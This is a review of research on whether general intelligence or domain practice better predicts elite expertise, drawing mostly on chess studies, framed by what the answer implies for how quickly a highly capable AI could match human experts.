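# Domain experience and general intelligence as predictors of elite human expertise, and what they imply for superhuman AI

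## General ability, domain experience and how prediction is measured

Psychologists who study expertise try to explain why some people become far better than others at chess, music, medicine, sport or science. Some stress general mental ability, which applies to any subject. Others stress experience, especially years of practice in the subject itself. A popular compromise is that intelligence explains why some beginners do better than others, while differences among masters come from practice.

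The Florida State University psychologist Anders Ericsson made the strongest version of the claim about intelligence in *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice Versus Identifying Optimal Practice* (2016). He wrote that beginners' performance frequently correlates with their IQ, but that the correlation disappears among experts because they have acquired mental mechanisms specific to their field, which replace whatever tests of general ability measure. The claim about practice goes back to a 1993 article by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, who held that differences "even among elite performers, are closely related to assessed amounts of deliberate practice". According to *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, they also rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports. Campitelli and Gobet's milder version for chess, which appears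 in the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*, is that the game may attract bright children who at first reason their way to good play, but that later they must practise hard and intelligence doesn't help much.

The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because a future AI system could far exceed people in general ability and still have little experience of a field such as business, persuasion or military strategy. If experience replaces ability as the main predictor of performance at the highest level, such a system might have to gain experience in each field before it could outperform the best people there. It might need much less experience if ability remains a strong predictor at that level.

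### Ability, experience and expertise

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests as different as a vocabulary test and a set of visual puzzles. General cognitive ability, or g, is what scores on such different tests have in common. IQ is the usual estimate of it, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Fluid reasoning is the narrower ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists usually measure it with abstract puzzles such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Many studies use a Raven's score as a stand-in for g, and studies of soldiers often use the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, a United States military entrance test of verbal and mathematical skill. The two tests are not quite interchangeable, because schooling helps more with mathematics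 questions than with abstract puzzles.

Domain experience is everything a person has learned by working, practising or studying in one field. The 1993 article divided it by purpose. Work, such as a concert or a competition, is done for an external reward, play is done for pleasure, and deliberate practice is structured to improve performance. By these definitions, a tournament game is work, while doing endgame exercises alone is deliberate practice. The distinction is not always clear, however. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) points out that chess players in an earlier survey rated tournaments as the most important activity for getting better.

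Ericsson defined deliberate practice in different ways over the years. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) collects his definitions, some of which require a teacher to design the exercises, while others let learners design their own. In his 2016 commentary, Ericsson used the strict definition, in which a coach or teacher designs individual training to improve particular aspects of a performance. He came to call self-directed work towards a clear goal purposeful practice. Hambrick and colleagues keep the broad definition, which includes any structured activity meant to improve performance, whoever designs it. The broad definition is probably more useful for comparing fields, since many have no professional coaches.

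Expertise means a measurable level of performance in one field. It is a matter of degree, so researchers do not have to set a cutoff for who counts as an expert. Ericsson's school prefers objective results on tasks typical of the field to indirect signs such as credentials or raters' opinions (Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing, 2015, *Rethinking Expertise*). Chess suits this approach unusually well because every serious player has an Elo rating, a number computed from game results. A rating of about 2000 marks an expert, 2200 a master and 2500 a grandmaster. Managers have no comparable measure, so researchers often use their pay or supervisors' ratings instead.

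### Correlation and variance explained

A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures move together across a group of people. It ranges from −1, where one measure falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, where both rise together in a straight line. At 0, the two have no straight-line relation. Statisticians call the square of r the variance explained, meaning the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

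Gobet and Campitelli surveyed 104 Argentinian chess players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. For each year of their chess careers, the players reported how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had spent studying or playing with others. The researchers multiplied the weekly figures by 52 and added up the years. They put the totals on a logarithmic scale, where going from 100 to 1,000 hours counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Among the 90 players with usable answers on solitary study, hours studied alone correlated with national rating at r = 0.42, which means solitary study explained about 18% of the variance in rating (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

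The 18% describes how well hours of study predict the differences in players' ratings, not how much of a player's strength came from study. The ratings had a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, of about 221 points, so someone who guessed the average for every player would typically be off by that much. Knowing each player's hours of solitary study would reduce the typical error to about 200 points. That is a real improvement, but it leaves most of the differences between players unexplained.

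How much of the variance practice explains also depends on which hours are counted. Hambrick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 for solitary and group practice combined, but in the original paper that figure is for solitary study alone. Total practice correlated with rating at 0.57, which accounts for 32% of the variance. Excluding the nine players who reported no solitary study raises the share explained by solitary study from 18% to 24%.

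Ericsson objected to adding up all hours of practice because this assumes that every hour does equal good. He cited a study of middle-distance runners in which total practice correlated at only 0.12 with performance, although several specific kinds of training, such as weight training for power, clearly distinguished national-level men from club runners. The objection has some merit, but the strict definition of deliberate practice has not predicted performance much better. Hambrick and colleagues point to a later reanalysis, which Ericsson took part in, where practice that included individual teaching correlated at 0.56 with performance and self-directed practice at 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among insurance salespeople, the number of cases they handled, a measure of ordinary work, correlated at 0.37 with sales, compared with 0.21 for current deliberate practice.

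People also misremember how much they practised. Reliability is how closely a measure agrees with itself when repeated, and for recalled lifetime practice it is typically between 0.7 and 0.8. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so researchers correct for it by dividing r by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If practice and rating both had a reliability of 0.80, the correlation of 0.42 would become 0.42 / 0.80, or about 0.53, and the variance explained would rise from 18% to 28%. If the assumed reliabilities are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high.

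A correlation between performance and either ability or practice describes the group in which it was measured. It usually shrinks when the group covers only part of the range, an effect known as range restriction. The correlation also does not establish a cause. Gobet and Campitelli note that strong players may study more because winning rewards them for it. That would produce a correlation even if the extra study did not improve their play.

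### Change within a person and differences between people

Everyone in this debate agrees that training works. In a classic experiment that Hambrick and colleagues recount, a college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and went from recalling 7 digits, which is ordinary, to 79. The specialised knowledge behind a golf swing or a chess move also has to be learned. These facts show that a person can improve with training, but they don't settle the disputed question of how far differences in practice explain the differences between people.

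Hambrick and colleagues illustrate the point with the learning curves of four imaginary people. The example below has the same design but uses invented numbers. Everyone starts at zero and improves steadily with practice, gaining the number of points per 1,000 hours shown in brackets.

| Learner | Hours practised | Everyone learns equally fast | Quick learners practise least | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
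| Ana | 1,000 | 10 (10) | 40 (40) | 24 (24) |
| Ben | 2,000 | 20 (10) | 36 (18) | 30 (15) |
| Clara | 3,000 | 30 (10) | 30 (10) | 30 (10) |
| Dan | 4,000 | 40 (10) | 24 (6) | 24 (6) |
| Correlation of hours with score | | 1 | about −1 | 0 |

When all four learn at the same speed, differences in hours account for all the differences in score, and Dan is best because he practised most. When the quick learners practise least, Dan has four times Ana's hours and the lowest score of the group. In the mixture, Ben and Clara score 30 while Ana, with the fewest hours, and Dan, with the most, both score 24, so scores show no overall trend with hours. In every column, though, each learner would score zero without practice and would gain from another thousand hours, so the correlation of −1 is no reason for Dan to practise less.

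General ability could help explain the numbers in brackets. In a piano study that Hambrick and colleagues describe, people with little or no musical experience learned a simple piece, and general intelligence explained about 30% of the differences in how fast they learned. The study doesn't show whether this holds after the beginner stage. In chess, people reach high levels at very different speeds, whatever the cause. Among 34 players in Gobet and Campitelli's study who had become masters, the fastest needed 3,016 hours of total practice and the slowest 23,608. Faulty memory probably accounts for some of this nearly eightfold difference, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

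The two levels sometimes agree. In an example from *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, taller people are usually heavier, and a growing child gains weight along with height. The levels disagree in Hamaker's typing example, which *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* discusses. Across typists, speed and errors can correlate negatively, since skilled typists are both faster and more accurate, but any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Both correlations are correct, because the first describes differences between typists and the second describes changes within one typist.

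### Three separate claims

The slogan about beginners and masters combines three claims: ability predicts less at the top, practice predicts more there, and nobody gets there without experience. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false.

The circumvention hypothesis holds that general ability predicts performance less well among stronger performers, because acquired knowledge lets experts bypass the limits of their ability. Ericsson sometimes wrote that the correlation diminishes and sometimes that it vanishes, and evidence that it diminishes is not enough to show that it vanishes. A proper test has to compare the correlation among weaker performers with the correlation among stronger ones. Hambrick and colleagues illustrate why with a study of musicians, in which Raven's scores correlated with musical accomplishment at 0.25 among high-school band members, 0.24 among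 university music students and 0.12 among conservatory students. Only the 0.25 was statistically significant, and Ericsson cited the study in his favour. But the three correlations do not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show a decline.

Even if the decline is real, it does not show who can become an expert. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* suggests that expertise is not only for the highly intelligent, because aptitude tests have predicted expert performance poorly. That may be true, but physicians have already passed selective examinations, so a weak correlation among them is weak evidence of how the people who failed would have performed.

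Ability and practice can both become weaker predictors of performance at the top, so a lower correlation for ability does not imply a higher one for practice. If both fall, the differences among masters would come from starting age, coaching, motivation, luck and measurement error. The 1993 article claimed only that practice remains closely related to performance among the elite, and evidence from sport gives even that claim little support. Pooling many studies, Hambrick and colleagues report that deliberate practice explained about 20% of the variance in sports performance overall and 1% among athletes at national level or above.

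The association between practice and performance can even change sign. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, found that the better junior athletes had practised their main sport more than their rivals, whereas world-class adults had practised it less than national-level adults. They argue that range restriction cannot explain a reversal. Other kinds of selection might, because the simulations and the chess and athletics records in *Studying the Best Can Mislead* indicate that choosing people for their success can by itself make a useful predictor look harmful. Either way, the comparison does not support the idea that practice matters more among the best.

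Correlations among masters can hardly test the claim that nobody reaches the top without experience, because that claim is about each person's path. Every grandmaster knows the rules of chess, so knowing the rules cannot predict which grandmaster will win, but nobody becomes a grandmaster without them. The Argentinian data fit the claim. The masters reported an average of 11,053 hours of total practice before they reached that level, and none reported fewer than about 3,000. Some other players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters, which is why Gobet and Campitelli call practice necessary but not sufficient. A sample of 34 human masters cannot show how low the minimum could be for a learner much quicker than any of these players.

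## Theories of how experience could replace general ability

If general ability stops predicting performance among experts, they must have learned something that replaces the ability beginners rely on. Some psychologists think it is a large store of familiar patterns. Others point to trained memory or to skills that have become automatic. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who studied job performance, held that experience does not replace ability, because more able people learn more from the same experience.

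### Chunks and templates

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players choose a move. He found that masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but did not consider more moves or look further ahead. He also tested players' memory by showing them a position from a master game they did not know for 2 to 15 seconds, then asking them to rebuild it on another board. As Gobet recounts in *Expert Memory* (1998), a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player, who was still a good club player, placed barely half.

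Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scrambled other positions by putting the pieces on random squares, the master placed only about two correctly, slightly fewer than the other two players. His general memory was apparently ordinary, and his advantage depended on positions that made sense as chess.

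Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw the pieces in familiar groups, which they called chunks. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but an item can be a whole group of pieces. To find the groups, they timed the players as they put the pieces back. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other often defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause had little more in common than would be expected by chance. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three common types, such as chains of pawns and castled kings.

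The theory also explains how masters find good moves. A player who has met a pattern many times stores it in long-term memory, together with moves that tend to work when it appears. When the pattern turns up in a game, the player recognises it and a promising move comes to mind. The master then needs reasoning mainly to check that move, while a beginner has to work out a move by reasoning. If tests of fluid reasoning measure the ability to work out moves, they should predict playing strength less well as players store more patterns, except in unfamiliar positions.

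By one estimate, a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and Chase and Simon thought that learning that many takes at least ten years. But their theory assumes that memorising a new pattern takes only about eight seconds. At that rate, a player could memorise 50,000 patterns in about 111 hours. Most of the ten years must therefore go on other things, such as coming across the patterns and relearning forgotten ones. Gobet adds that players must learn plans and moves and connect them to the patterns.

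Chase and Simon tested only three players, but later experiments broadly confirmed their result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments with scrambled boards. The strongest group did better than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small, about one more piece recalled for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. Chunking can explain it, because someone who knows thousands of patterns will sometimes spot one that arises by chance. But a slightly better general memory would have the same effect. Gobet and Simon rejected that explanation because of a few older studies, including one from 1927 in which masters did better than other people only on tests that involved chess.

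The psychologist Dennis Holding put more weight on analysis. He argued that masters search ahead more and better than weaker players, and are better at judging the resulting positions. Experiments with very brief glimpses of a position count against analysis as an explanation of chess memory. In one that Gobet describes, players saw eight pieces on a miniature board for 150 milliseconds, which is too short to analyse a position. Good club players still recalled 6.7 of the pieces, compared with 4.5 for weaker players.

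Analysis may still matter for choosing a move. De Groot's positions may have been too simple to need a deep search. *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* (Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar, 2025) describes a later experiment, with three harder positions and only three players, in which skill did affect how deeply players searched. If that result holds more generally, masters still do a good deal of reasoning, and general ability could help them.

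Chunking theory had a more serious problem with short-term memory. In an experiment by Neil Charness, players waited 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and some of them did another task in the meantime. The task should have wiped the position from short-term memory, but recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Chase and Simon had also expected all their players to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's chunks being larger, but the master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3.

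Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that the patterns a player knows best grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a particular opening, and slots for details that vary. Creating a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a second or less, so a master can quickly memorize a familiar type of position by recalling one template and filling in its slots. This would explain how masters can remember four or five boards after seeing each for only a few seconds. The template also brings to mind plans that suit the position, so the player has less to work out.

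Gobet, one of the two inventors of template theory, compared four theories with the evidence on chess memory and judged that template theory fitted best. His comparison does not show that the knowledge in templates is independent of general ability. Scherbakova and colleagues cite a study in which fluid reasoning explained 16% of the variance in chess memory.

### Trained memory and the circumvention hypothesis

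Ericsson's circumvention hypothesis grew out of the experiment in which a student, Steve Faloon, learned to memorise 79 digits. Ericsson describes him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a thoroughly typical undergraduate. An earlier study had shown that students could improve their memory for digits but had not explained how, so Ericsson and Chase set out to observe how they did it. Faloon, a runner, began to turn digits into race times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged the times into groups, and the groups into larger groups, so that he could recall them in order.

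Faloon had learned to put digits into long-term memory quickly, along with cues for retrieving them. His short-term memory had not grown, because he could recall only about six letters when the experimenters switched to those. Chase and Ericsson connected this with older observations of experts who seemed to exceed the normal limits of memory, such as telegraph operators who could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch later extended the idea to chess, medicine and reading. They argued that experts use long-term memory as if it were extra working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while thinking.

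This suggests how experience could make general ability less important. Working memory is closely related to general ability, and it is a great advantage to beginners, who have to keep the rules, the situation and the possible responses in mind all at once. Experts who can store much of this in long-term memory rely less on working memory, so a better one should help them little. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports that correlations between measures of different cognitive abilities are sometimes almost perfect after correction for measurement error.

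The digit experiment is good evidence that a person can work around a mental limit in one task. It is much weaker evidence about expertise in general, because memorising digits is a narrow task that Faloon could reduce to a routine. One learner's progress also cannot show whether ability predicts who does best after training.

If the effects of ability and knowledge simply add together, higher ability helps an expert as much as it helps a novice, but if Ericsson is right, it helps less as knowledge grows. Psychologists have since looked for this decline among workers and in laboratory tasks.

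Gobet doubts that chess masters do what Faloon did. If they stored each piece separately on a mental board, they would have to store up to 32 pieces in five seconds, about one every 160 milliseconds. The trained memorisers Ericsson studied needed at least a second for each item. Masters can also place about 70% of the pieces correctly after seeing a position for one second. Ericsson's theory could allow masters to store whole patterns instead of single pieces, but then pattern recognition explains most of their performance, and trained memory adds little.

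### Skills that become automatic

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed in 1988 that different abilities matter at different stages of learning, and restated the theory in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989). A learner driver, for instance, first has to understand what to do and try out ways of doing it, which demands attention and reasoning. General ability predicts performance best at this stage. With practice, the separate steps merge into faster routines, and perceptual speed (how quickly a person can compare simple symbols) becomes more important. Eventually the driver can change gear without thinking, and the remaining differences between people depend mostly on how quickly and accurately they move.

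In Ackerman's theory, people reach the later stages only if the task is consistent, which means the same situation always calls for the same response. A person can soon press the left key for a 6 automatically if that key is always correct, but has to keep thinking if the correct key changes on every trial. Ackerman predicted that on a completely inconsistent task, the correlation between general ability and performance would not fall, however long people practised. Most real work has both consistent and inconsistent parts. A surgeon ties much the same knot every time, but has to think when an operation goes wrong in an unexpected way.

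Ackerman's own experiments are reasonable evidence for the theory's claim that ability can matter less after practice, but not for its claim that consistency is the reason. Hambrick (1998) notes in *Ackerman (1988)*, a critical summary of the eight experiments, that the correlation between performance and general ability fell with practice in six of them. However, it fell about as steeply when the targets in a search task kept changing as when they stayed the same. In the most complex task, a simulation of air traffic control, the decline was not statistically significant.

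Ackerman meant the theory only for skills that depend on movement, such as operating simple machinery, and explicitly excluded chess mastery and solving physics problems. He also did not expect the correlation with ability to reach zero, because some people find better methods at the start and keep that advantage, while others never reach the automatic stage.

Practice can also make people's performance more alike. In 24 experiments that Ackerman reviewed, with 9 to 200 minutes of practice, the spread of people's response times shrank by an average of 34%. The correlation between ability and performance can stay the same while this happens, because it does not depend on the size of the differences. Higher ability may therefore bring a smaller practical advantage after practice, even when it predicts performance just as well.

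### Ability as the speed of learning

Schmidt and Hunter agreed that experts perform well because of what they know, but thought that general ability largely determines how quickly people learn it. Econlib (2013), an economics website, quotes a summary of this research which says that more able people acquire more job knowledge and acquire it faster. The same passage compares critics of the research, who missed this mechanism, to the geologists who rejected continental drift because they could not imagine what would move the continents.

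The main evidence comes from *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986), which combined four studies covering 1,474 people in jobs of medium complexity. It used path analysis, which assumes an order of causes and estimates how much of each influence passes through each step. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on how well people did on samples of their work. Experience improved performance largely by increasing knowledge, and ability worked in a similar way. With experience held constant, the direct effect of ability on knowledge was considerably larger, which fits the idea that abler people learn more in the same time.

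Path analysis cannot show that the assumed order of causes is correct. The workers also had only two or three years of experience on average, so the study provides little evidence about elite experts. Supervisors' ratings should be treated cautiously as a measure of performance, because job knowledge affected them several times more strongly than performance on the work samples did, perhaps because supervisors notice what people know more easily than how well they work. Schmidt and Hunter claimed more broadly in *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) that ability predicts performance within an occupation better than job experience does.

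Under this theory, experience can appear to circumvent mental limits. Suppose one employee learns 10 useful facts a month and another learns seven. After a year they know 120 and 84 facts, and after three years 360 and 252, so the gap keeps growing. But if the job involves only 400 facts worth knowing, the faster learner knows them all after 40 months and the slower one catches up after about 57. Experience would then seem to have replaced ability, although neither employee has circumvented any limit. In a field where there is always more to learn, the faster learner would stay ahead.

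If ability makes little difference among workers with equal job knowledge, Ericsson could take this as evidence that knowledge has replaced ability. Schmidt and Hunter would expect the same result, because they think ability improves performance mainly by increasing job knowledge, which is equal in this comparison. A better test is to compare people with equal experience and see whether those with higher ability still know more and perform better after many years.

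Schmidt and Hunter's account is compatible with chunking. A master may choose moves by recognising patterns, with little conscious reasoning, but may still have needed high general ability to learn those patterns quickly. General ability would then matter mainly during the years of learning.

### When people learn from experience

These theories all assume that people can learn the right things from experience. The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who seem to have done so, such as firefighters who make good decisions under pressure. In his recognition-primed decision model, experts recognise a situation as typical and so know what to aim for, what to expect next and what people usually do in such cases. They rarely compare a list of options. If the situation is unfamiliar, they imagine how it might have come about and what would happen if they tried a particular action. Experts therefore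 rely mostly on pattern recognition in familiar situations, but may still need to reason a good deal in unusual ones.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala retells one of Klein's best-known cases. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect. The room was also far too hot for a small fire, and strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He had probably sensed that this fire did not match the many others he had seen, though he at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. The story illustrates the model well, but one case cannot show how often such feelings are wrong.

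Some professionals seem to gain little skill from years of experience. In 1992 James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers broadly agreed that experts perform well or badly. In Sotala's reproduction of the list, the good performers include weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, physicists and accountants. The poor performers include clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Shanteau noticed that the first group tend to face similar tasks repeatedly, find out quickly whether they were right and have formal tools for analysing their mistakes. Most of the second group judge or predict human behaviour.

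The list is more than 30 years old, and it sorts whole occupations even though a single job can include both kinds of task. An accountant, for example, may be excellent at spotting errors in the books but poor at predicting which clients will go bankrupt. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to the conditions for learning than as a ranking of professions.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman, best known for his research on errors of judgement, set out two such conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The field must contain stable cues, which are signs that reliably accompany particular outcomes or the success of particular actions. People must also get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The cues do not have to be perfect. Good poker players often lose a hand, but over many hands they can learn which decisions improve their chances.

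Both conditions are necessary. If outcomes depend mostly on chance, people have little to learn however much feedback they get. If the cues are reliable but feedback is poor, people may never discover them. A parole officer, for example, may wait years to find out whether a released prisoner offends again, and never learns what the prisoners who stayed in prison would have done.

When either condition fails, experience can do little to replace general ability. Ability may not predict performance well in such cases either, because the outcomes may be too hard for anyone to foresee.

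### What the theories predict

The theories differ most clearly in what they imply for very experienced people. The entries for chunking and recognition-primed decisions are inferences, because both theories are mainly about how experts perceive and decide.

| Theory | What experience does | Correlation between ability and performance as experience grows |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking and template theory | Lets people recognise what they once had to work out | Falls in familiar situations, less so in new ones |
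| Circumvention hypothesis | Lets people get round limits such as working memory | Falls, in the strong version to zero |
| Ackerman, consistent tasks | Makes performance automatic | Falls to a low level, though not necessarily to zero |
| Ackerman, changing tasks | Improves performance without making it automatic | Falls little, or not at all if nothing is consistent |
| Schmidt and Hunter | Builds job knowledge, faster in abler people | Stays positive, unless everyone learns all there is to know |
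| Recognition-primed decisions, under Kahneman and Klein's conditions | Builds reliable intuition | Falls in familiar situations if the conditions hold; otherwise experience changes little |

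## Chess players compared at one point in time, and the effect of selection

The simplest way to find out whether chess masters stop depending on general ability is to give mental tests to players of different strengths and see how closely the scores follow their skill. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik tested eight grandmasters and found no advantage in general intelligence over people who did not play chess. Eighty years later, Ericsson and two co-authors wrote in the Harvard Business Review that there is "no correlation between IQ and expert performance" in chess and several other fields.

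Many of the chess studies were too small to support such a claim. With 25 players, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.24, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in five. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. The search covered 2,287 articles and found 19 studies, with 1,779 people in all, that measured both a mental ability and chess skill.

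### How closely ability and chess skill go together

Fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.24, accounting for about 6% of the variance in skill. The correlations were similar for short-term memory (0.25), processing speed (0.24) and general knowledge, including vocabulary (0.22). Players who score higher on these tests tend to be stronger, but no single test predicts strength well. Measures specific to chess usually predict it much better. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study in which one such measure correlated with rating at 0.68.

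The six correlations from full IQ tests averaged only 0.10. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.38. One group of elite children, whose IQ and rating correlated at −0.51, lowered the average. Without that group, the average is 0.24, the same as for fluid reasoning.

Numerical tests had the highest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35, followed by verbal tests at 0.19 and visuospatial tests, such as copying patterns with blocks, at 0.13. This order is surprising if good players win by picturing the board. However, more than 90% of those who took numerical tests were children without a chess ranking, while most of those who took visuospatial tests had one, so the correlations are hard to compare. In a group of 90 adult players who took both kinds of test, numerical scores correlated with rating at between 0.38 and 0.45, and visuospatial scores at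 between −0.07 and 0.30, so the difference between the two kinds of test is probably real.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later corrected *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* because they had misapplied the formula that adjusts for overlapping results when the same people take several tests. Without this adjustment, a meta-analysis that counts each result as independent evidence appears more precise than it is. The correction lowered the average correlation across the four abilities from 0.24 to 0.22. The results for fluid reasoning and memory remained statistically significant, but those for general knowledge and processing speed did not.

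### Ranked and unranked players

The difference between ranked players, who had an official rating, and unranked players matters most for the circumvention hypothesis. Fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players (10% of the variance) and 0.14 among ranked players (2%). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. According to Hambrick and colleagues, the correction widened the gap slightly, changing the correlations to 0.33 and 0.10.

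This is what Ericsson would expect, but the ranked and unranked players also differed in age. All the unranked samples had an average age below 18, while the ranked samples included both young players and adults. Splitting the ranked samples by age gives three groups in total, shown here with the original figures.

| Group | People | Correlation of fluid reasoning with chess skill | 95% confidence interval |
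|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked, under 18 | 1,267 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Ranked, under 18 | 125 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.53 |
| Ranked adults | 212 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

Among young players, the correlation hardly changes with rank, and most of the fall comes between ranked children and ranked adults. The interval for ranked children is too wide to establish this pattern, but the headline comparison could mainly reflect age. An age effect could still fit Ericsson's explanation, since adults have usually played longer and had more time to replace reasoning with knowledge. It could also arise because many weaker players quit before adulthood.

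Researchers also measured skill differently in the two groups. They always used ratings for ranked players, and nearly always used a chess test made up of set problems for unranked players. Such a test resembles an intelligence test, because people work alone on unfamiliar puzzles, often under a time limit. Some of the higher correlation among unranked players may therefore reflect skill at taking tests.

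A study of the board game Go suggests that this is a serious problem. Hambrick and colleagues describe how Masunaga and Horn gave 263 players, from beginners to professionals, tests of fluid reasoning and a test of choosing good moves. Reasoning correlated with the choice of moves at 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals. These correlations do not differ significantly, although there were only 20 professionals. But when the researchers measured skill by official rank, its correlation with reasoning was not significant at any level.

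Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the test presented unfamiliar positions, while in a real game a skilled player can steer towards familiar ones. If so, experts work around the limits of their reasoning partly by choosing which problems they face. Another explanation is that players within each level had similar ranks, which left little variation for reasoning to predict. Either way, comparing beginners' test scores with experts' ratings could make reasoning appear less useful to experts even if it were equally useful to both groups.

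The meta-analysis also compared weaker and stronger samples using ratings throughout. Fluid reasoning correlated with rating at 0.10 in samples with an average rating below 2000, and at −0.10 in samples averaging 2000 or more. The difference is in the direction Ericsson predicted but is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The interval for the stronger samples runs from −0.34 to 0.14, which is consistent with either a modest benefit from ability or a substantial negative correlation.

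Not every ability was less predictive among ranked players. The correlation for visuospatial tests was 0.25 among unranked players and 0.05 among ranked ones, but for verbal tests it was nearly the same in both groups (0.17 and 0.18). If chess knowledge replaced general ability as a whole, verbal scores should also have been less predictive among ranked players. But the verbal estimates are imprecise, with intervals from about zero to 0.33.

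Results are mixed among beginners as well. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) studied 51 Mexican university students with 6 to 24 months of basic training. Their memory for real chess positions explained 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings. Students with higher working-memory scores also tended to have higher ratings, but adding those scores to memory for positions did not significantly improve the prediction. Performance on two puzzles that test planning and flexible thinking did not predict ratings. Knowledge of the game may therefore become a better predictor of skill than general ability very early in training. However, the sample was small, and the ratings came from a test with only ten chess puzzles.

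### Two studies with opposite results

Two well-known studies from 2007 are often cited on opposite sides. In one, Grabner, Stern and Neubauer tested 90 adult tournament players with ratings from 1311 to 2387 and found a correlation of 0.35 between IQ and rating. The confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.52 is wide, but it excludes zero. An earlier study of 47 adults by the same three researchers had found no significant correlation. Grabner later reviewed the evidence. Pacific Standard's *Expert Chess Players Are Smart. Yes, That Was Questioned* quotes his conclusion that expert players score significantly higher on intelligence tests than comparison groups and that playing strength is related to intelligence.

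The other study, *Does chess need intelligence?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2006), produced the correlation of −0.51. It covered 57 children from school chess clubs in Oxfordshire who had been playing for about four years on average. The researchers estimated each child's IQ from four parts of a standard intelligence test and measured chess skill with a 55-item test. They estimated practice from interviews with the children, questionnaires sent to parents and diaries the children kept for about half a year. Most of this practice was ordinary play at the club, so little of it was deliberate practice in any strict sense.

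In the whole group, chess test scores correlated 0.55 with IQ and 0.90 with practice. Age and gender together explained 43% of the variance in these scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57%, and adding practice raised it to 86%. IQ still made a small but significant contribution after the researchers accounted for practice.

They then looked separately at 23 boys who regularly played in competitions. These boys had an average IQ of 133, compared with 114 for the other children, and had typically played for about 630 hours, compared with about 80. Among the 23 boys, those with higher IQs had lower ratings. After the researchers accounted for age and practice, IQ no longer significantly predicted rating, while practice remained a strong predictor.

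The negative correlation also depends on the measure of skill. IQ correlated with the same boys' chess test scores at only −0.21, which is not statistically significant, and had almost no relation to their memory for chess positions. Bilalić and colleagues thought ratings were probably the best of the four measures because they were based on many competitive games and agreed closely with coaches' judgements. The study therefore provides no evidence that intelligence helped these boys outplay one another, but a sample of 23 children is too small to show that intelligence is a handicap.

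Ability predicted rating in the mixed group of adults but not in the elite group of boys. The way the researchers chose their players is a more likely explanation for this difference than the circumvention hypothesis, which says that ability stops mattering once players become strong enough. The adults' ratings spanned more than 1,000 points and the boys' only 445, and the boys had already succeeded well enough to compete. The boys were also elite only for their age. Their ratings ran from 1390 to 1835, so even the best of them fell short of expert level, while some of the adults were masters. If the circumvention hypothesis were right, ability should have predicted rating better among the boys than among the adults.

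### What a narrow range does to a correlation

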